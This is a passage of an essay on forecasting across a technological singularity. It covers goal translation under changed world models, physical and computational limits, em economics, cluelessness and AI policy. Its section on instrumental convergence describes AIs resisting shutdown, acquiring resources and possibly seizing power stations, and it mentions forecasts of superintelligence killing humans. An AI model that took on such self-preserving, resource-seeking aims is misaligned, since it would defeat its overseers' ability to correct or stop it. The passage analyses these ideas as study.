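His example is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's procedure looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones, and another map back, such that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there and translates the answer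 back, the result should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts. The two models should also agree as closely as possible about what the agent will see. The value of a new cell is then

new value = sum of (probability that it matches an old cell × value of that old cell)

A computer search from random starting points found several maps that it could not improve with small changes. The table shows the best map from ten runs, with rounded values. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, which is to stand in the third of the four old cells.

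| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal survives because both corridors have a right end that the agent can recognize. The second goal changes. The agent used to value only one cell, but now it half-values another, and nothing it learned about the corridor shows that it should want this.

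De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, which would not be true of an agent that rebuilt itself. He leaves open what to do in those cases, how to handle models that change continuously, and how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

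A translation can also match the predictions well and still build in an answer to a moral question that nobody has considered. Suppose a program's goal is to keep the tenant alive, and its model represents her as either running or stopped. It then learns that anywhere from zero to 1,000 copies of her can exist. If the program can observe only whether someone answers when it calls her name, the best-matching translation might treat zero copies as "stopped" and any other number as "running". One copy would then satisfy the goal as fully as 1,000, so the program would have no reason to stop a vandal from deleting 999 of them.

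## What can be predicted across the break, and how to act where nothing can

If programmers told a machine to keep the tenant alive without imagining that anyone could copy her, their goal would not fit a world where copying was possible. People who make plans for life after a singularity could make the same mistake. They can reduce the risk by relying on facts that would constrain any mind, however alien. Writers have looked for such facts in physics, mathematics and economics, and in what minds want.

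### What physics rules out

In his comment for the 1998 symposium, the physicist Michael Nielsen called a future predictable if we have reason to think some possibilities more likely than others. Before the 1996 American election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. To predict a world dominated by machines, Nielsen suggested starting with what can't happen. Under special relativity, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, so superintelligences very probably can't do either.

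People can discover such limits without any new physics. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. If a person's mind depended on the exact quantum state of her brain, which few neuroscientists believe, no machine could make a perfect copy of her.

The speed of light also limits how far minds could merge. The nearest star beyond the sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a mind here would wait more than eight years for an answer from a mind there. If it thought a million times faster than we do, the wait would feel like eight million years. Vinge expected the concept of a self to fail because minds would share thoughts over fast connections, but no connection between stars can be fast. Minds around different stars would stay about as separate as people who know each other only by letter, and concepts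 that depend on separation, like "promise" and "rumor", could still apply to them.

A forecast that uses physics to rule something out can still be wrong. In 1862 Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun had almost certainly not lit the earth for 500 million years, because no source of heat he knew of would have lasted that long. He made an exception for unknown sources, and the sun, which is about 4.6 billion years old, turned out to run on one of them, nuclear fusion. The law that energy is conserved has held up, but Kelvin's list of heat sources was incomplete. The forecast that superintelligences can't get more energy out of a star than it contains relies on that law, so it is safer than the forecast that they will need solar panels, which assumes that we already know all the ways to get energy.

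Yampolskiy repeats another argument for the light-speed limit, this one from Arbital. If faster travel were possible, aliens from very distant places would have had time to reach us, and none seem to have come. This is weak evidence, since there may be no aliens.

Physical limits can be stated with few concepts that depend on human life, mainly "place", "time", "energy" and "signal", so we can infer little from them about how anyone will live. Nielsen was unsure whether we could say much about future political and economic institutions.

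### Limits on computation

Nielsen hoped that computer science would supply limits too. A short description can specify an enormous circuit, just as "a one followed by a billion zeros" specifies an enormous number. Working out what such a circuit does takes exponential time in general, so the work can multiply every time the description gets a little longer. Computer scientists have proved this for ordinary computers, so even a superintelligence running on one would face this limit. The standard proof doesn't cover machines that make random choices, as quantum computers can, so for quantum computers the limit is widely believed but not proved. Nielsen mistakenly wrote that it had been proved for them as well.

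In October and November 2026 AI systems settled several beliefs of this kind, which gives us a way to check how reliable they were.

| Problem | What experts believed | What the proofs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the permanent of a table of numbers | No quick method uses only addition and multiplication | Correct |
| 3SUM: do three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero? | About n² steps are necessary | About n^1.9992 are enough |
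| Shortest routes between every pair of *n* places | About n³ steps are necessary | About n^2.9995 are enough |
| 3SAT: can *n* yes-or-no choices satisfy a list of conditions? | Exponential time is necessary | Somewhat less is enough |
| Multiplying two tables with *n* rows and columns | Many expected methods close to n² | About n^2.25 arithmetic operations are necessary and enough |

*VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the first result. If a table has *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, its determinant is *ad* − *bc* and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with ten rows and ten columns, each formula has 3,628,800 products. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly *n*³ steps for a table with *n* rows. In the 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable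 shortcut, meaning that as *n* grows, the number of additions and multiplications required to compute it eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. Anthropic and OpenAI have now both published proofs.

This limit may not bind in practice. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, while Anthropic's proof shows only that at least about

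2^(c·(log₂ n)^(4/3))

are necessary, for some constant *c*. If *c* were 1, this number would be smaller than n³ for every table with fewer than 2²⁷ rows, or about 134 million. For smaller tables, the theorem would not even rule out a method as fast as the usual one for the determinant. It also covers only machines that add and multiply whole numbers as units. Fortnow points out that ordinary computers, which can work on individual digits, may be more powerful.

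The 3SUM result shows how an expected limit can fail even when mathematicians have proved a narrower version of it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) mentions earlier proofs that 3SUM takes about n² steps for any method that only compares certain simple sums of the numbers. Those proofs are still correct, but they don't cover the new algorithm, which turns the numbers into a network and counts triangles in it. Experts had expected the limit to hold for every method, mostly because so many people had tried and failed to beat it. Like Kelvin's list of heat sources, those failed attempts reflected what people knew at the time.

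However, relying on the refuted limit would hardly have hurt a forecaster. For a list of a billion numbers, the change from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, if we ignore constant factors. Saving half the steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch reports that he had believed four well-known assumptions about which problems are hard, and was right about one. Machines proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are hard to solve even roughly, and refuted his beliefs about 3SUM, shortest routes and 3SAT. That is a poor record, but four cases are a small sample and not a random one. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems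 and that the model solved roughly a tenth. Gasarch's score leaves out assumptions that survived because nobody could prove or refute them.

Experts can also expect too few limits. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that people would find ways to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns in close to n² steps. OpenAI proved that this is impossible with arithmetic operations alone. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) gives the minimum as n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Two tables with 10,000 rows and columns therefore need at least 500 million of these operations, no matter who or what does the multiplying. Gasarch writes that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove such a limit.

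The most important assumed limit, P ≠ NP, is still unproven. It says that for some problems, checking a solution is quick but finding one is not. Aaronson put his confidence in it at 97%, lowered it to 95% after the 3SAT result and raised it to 96% after the result on the permanent. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof was not far off. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from people or machines. He adds that the answer might make little practical difference, because programs might solve the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP, and the method for finding solutions might be too slow to use even if P = NP.

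These results support trusting a proved limit for the kind of machine it covers, and treating an assumed limit as a good guess about what humans can do. The difference matters most in cryptography, which relies on assumed limits to protect secrets. Aaronson expects some future algorithms to break systems now in use.

### Competition

Bostrom suggested in 1998 that if several independent agents competed after a singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behavior predictable. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) develops a similar idea. An em is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems are cheap to copy and uses ordinary economics to work out what would follow.

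Suppose an em accountant earns $40 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone with the right to copy her can make another and keep the extra $39. People will therefore keep making copies until there are so many accountants that the wage falls to about $1. Hanson expects most ems to earn little more than they cost to run, and most to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

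The argument works even if nobody can follow what the ems are thinking. Rivalry between two equally good chess players makes the winner hard to predict, but among thousands of sellers it makes the price easier to predict. We still can't say which sellers will prosper.

The forecast requires more than one agent, and the concepts "owner", "cost" and "wage" must still apply. If a single mind controlled everything, it would have no one to pay. The forecast also depends on politics, because a government could keep em accountants' wages high by licensing only 1,000 of them. Hanson expected emulations to arrive before software that could do most human jobs, but so far software has progressed faster. His reasoning about copies also applies to such software, though much of the book's detail about how ems would live depends on their having human minds. Hanson thought the age of em might last only a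 year or two of calendar time, and he made few claims about what would follow.

### Goals that suit almost any purpose

We can't use competition to predict how a mind without rivals would behave, but we might be able to use its goals. In his 2008 essay on self-improving AI, Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals will usually achieve more if they keep running, improve their abilities, acquire resources and stop others from changing what they want. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence". In 1998 he had imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. To make them, it would seek energy and raw materials, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

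This argument depends on the concepts "goal", "resource" and "obstacle" still applying, but not "wage" or "person". It would fail for a mind whose aims never lasted long enough to plan for, which might be true of Roden's hyperplastic agents. It is weak for goals that are easy to satisfy. A machine whose goal was to build exactly one bench might build it, check it a few times and then have little use for more resources.

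Nielsen also suggested that very intelligent beings may not care to dominate everyone else, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. But the presidency would have left Feynman little time for physics. A machine that could copy itself would not have to choose, since one copy could run for office while the others continued doing research.

These shared reasons are also a better guide to what an agent will want than to what it will do. A machine that needs energy might build solar panels in space, buy power from humans or seize their power stations, depending on the resources and risks each involved. Yampolskiy suggests that all such aims reduce to becoming the most intelligent agent possible. That seems doubtful, because improving intelligence also takes resources, and the bench-builder might get more benches from another steelworks than from another improvement to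 its mind.

### The creators' values

Bostrom's "track hypothesis" is that the values of a superintelligence's builders would shape the world after a singularity. If it is right, it could allow more detailed forecasts. With advanced technology, a superintelligence would arrange matter to contain as much as possible of whatever it valued, and nothing would divert events once they were on the track toward that arrangement. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people will probably hold at the time and get a short list of possible futures.

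This assumes that one superintelligence, or one group with the same values, wins. If two with different values became equally powerful, they might bargain or fight, and the result might not resemble any future on the list. It also assumes that the builders get the values they intended. In 1998 Bostrom thought only a serious mistake would prevent this, but in *Superintelligence* (2014) he treated giving a machine the right values as a hard, unsolved problem.

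The hypothesis also depends on the builders' concepts. Suppose they want as many happy people as possible. If 1,000 identical copies count as 1,000 people, the machine could make one happy mind and copy it until matter ran out. If the copies count as one person, the machine would have to make every mind different. So the same stated value leads to two very different worlds, and the builders might never have considered which they meant.

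In 1998 Yudkowsky rejected nearly all of these constraints, saying that evolution, everyday physics and game theory would not survive. But to explain why, he made a prediction of his own. He thought a basketball in flight wastes matter that could be computing, and that a superintelligence would use the matter better. This assumes that the deeper laws of physics still hold and that the superintelligence has a goal that needs computers. He also thought superintelligent minds would be better than us at finding out what is truly good and more likely to act on it.

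He later abandoned that optimism. In a 2013 paper quoted by Yampolskiy, he and Marcello Herreshoff wrote that we might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, even if we can't predict its exact actions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares predicted that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human. Their argument draws partly on Omohundro's reasons, since humans use resources that a machine could put to other purposes. Many researchers think this forecast is far too confident. Whether or not it is right, it relies on familiar concepts such as death.

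### If the effects of our actions are unknowable

Bostrom objects that complete unpredictability would leave nobody a reason to try to make the singularity go well. Anyone who believes in complete unpredictability has to accept that consequence, though the objection doesn't show that the future is predictable. Vinge didn't hold so extreme a view. His 1993 essay recommended work on teams of humans and computers as a safer route to superhuman intelligence than machines alone, and he could not have judged it safer without some expectation about the results.

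Even someone who believed that nothing after a singularity can be predicted would have reasons to act. A company that poisons a river while building a data center harms people before any singularity, and people still have reason to keep their promises to their neighbors. These reasons don't help a government decide whether to speed up or slow down AI, because the largest effects of that choice would come after the singularity.

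Philosophers call a more ordinary version of this problem "cluelessness". In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. Almost anything we do may change who meets whom and which children are born, so the effects go on for centuries. Lenman concluded that we have hardly any idea which of our acts have the best results overall. He argued from this against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results.

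Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that there are two kinds of cluelessness and that only one is troubling. In simple cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect unforeseen benefits than unforeseen harms. Suppose that helping a driver change a tire does 1 unit of good, and that it is equally likely to lead, generations later, to 1,000,000 units of good or of harm. The expected value is

1 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 1

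so we should help.

In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Suppose a government could delay advanced AI by a year, with a known benefit of 1. The delay might give researchers time to make AI safe, which would be worth 1,000. Or it might let a more reckless country take the lead, which would be worth −1,000. If *p* is the probability of the good result, the expected value is

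1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 999

A reasonable person might think *p* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected value then ranges from −199 to 201, so the government can't tell whether delay is better than doing nothing. Raising the known benefit from 1 to 50 would not help, since the new range, −150 to 250, would still include zero.

If the government acted on a single best estimate of *p*, its decision would depend on a digit for which nobody has evidence, since the delay is worth 1 with *p* at 0.5 but −19 with *p* at 0.49. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that if we keep the whole range of estimates instead, we may be unable to say even that giving to a highly effective charity is better than giving to an ordinary one, which most people would find hard to accept.

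David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen suggest using rules of thumb that ignore remote effects, because simple rules sometimes do better than elaborate calculations when evidence is thin. But people have tested their rules of thumb in familiar conditions, which might not hold in a singularity. In 2025 Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed "bracketing", in which people set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. Bracketing works well for most everyday decisions, but in the decision about AI it would set aside most of what is at stake, and the answer could depend on how people group the effects before deciding which to ignore.

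Conceptual failure makes the problem worse, because in Greaves's kind of case the government can at least name what might happen. The bettor of 1800 who gave a probability of 0.2 to "something else" couldn't say what it was. If its value is *v*, it contributes 0.2*v* to the expected value of a plan, and nobody can estimate *v*. This doesn't matter if, for example, a city is choosing between two hospital designs and neither affects how likely the unknown outcome is or what it would be like, because 0.2*v* appears on both sides and cancels. But if one policy would raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the difference in expected value between the policies includes 0.1*v*. Starting an intelligence explosion would be such a policy, so when we decide whether to start one, we can't ignore outcomes we have failed to imagine.

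### Waiting and keeping options open

A natural response is to avoid decisions that nobody can undo until we know more. Suppose a government must choose between two policies, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing, and has no idea which is which. Choosing now has an expected value of 5. If waiting costs 1 and reveals the better policy, it is worth 9. If there is a probability *q* that nobody learns anything by waiting, it is worth

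10(1 − q) + 5q − 1 = 9 − 5q

This is more than 5 as long as *q* is below 0.8. So Popper's argument that we can't foresee future knowledge doesn't count against waiting for it. A better objection is that the world after a singularity might be incomprehensible, in which case *q* could be close to 1. Waiting would then help only before the singularity, or if machines could explain the choice to people.

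People can sometimes keep an option open without the concepts needed to describe it. In 1984 biologists read DNA from the museum skin of a quagga, a kind of zebra that had died out a century earlier. The people who first preserved the skin knew nothing about DNA. Preserving a forest, a language or a record may prove useful in the same way. But somebody has to be able to use the option later, and if a single all-powerful mind took control of the museum's collection, the museum could no longer decide what the skin was used for.

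Delaying irreversible choices also requires us to recognize them, and physics helps with some. Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If it launched self-copying probes at the highest speed any probe could reach, no later probe could catch them. A radio message could catch them, but it would stop only probes designed to obey it. A government could therefore identify the launch as irreversible without knowing what the superintelligence wanted.

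In other cases, whether an action is reversible depends on concepts that may not survive. Deleting one of the tenant's copies is reversible if a backup exists and all that matters is having a copy with her memories, but not if what matters is the life that this copy was living. Delay is also irreversible for those who die waiting for a cure that AI might have found.

### Preparing in advance

Waiting works badly when events move faster than people can decide. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, they point out, the Manhattan Project would have begun three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, later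 wrote that the US government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only a day to decide.

People would not think or learn any faster as technological change sped up, so the effect would be more than the same events happening sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

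One argument against leaving the hard questions to a superintelligence that shares our aims is that some problems, such as new weapons, will arrive before it does, and some solutions are possible only before it arrives. For example, two countries that might each win a race to superintelligence have a reason to agree that the winner will share power, but once one has won, it may no longer have that reason.

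Their proposals rely on present concepts to different degrees. They want democratic countries to share out data centers and chip production so that no one can monopolize AI. That plan needs the concepts "country", "democracy" and "data center" only until the danger of monopoly has passed. They also want people to start work now on rights for digital beings and on property in space, but those rules would have to keep working afterward. If a treaty gave every person an equal share of the asteroids, the tenant would get 1,000 shares if each of her copies counted as a person.

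The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how such rules can work and what they can leave unsettled. It was written two years before anyone walked on the moon. It forbids countries from claiming the moon as territory, and none has done so since. But it leaves unclear whether a company may own what it digs up there. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own such material, and lawyers still disagree about whether that fits the treaty.

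Drafters who expect a concept to become unclear can state a rule's purpose and who will decide cases its wording no longer settles. For example, a treaty on shares in asteroids might state that its purpose is to prevent anyone from gaining shares by copying themselves, and set up a court to apply it. The treaty would then depend less on the concept of "person" and more on "court" and "purpose". Those concepts could survive even if minds were copied and merged, but a court would be of little use if one mind made every decision.
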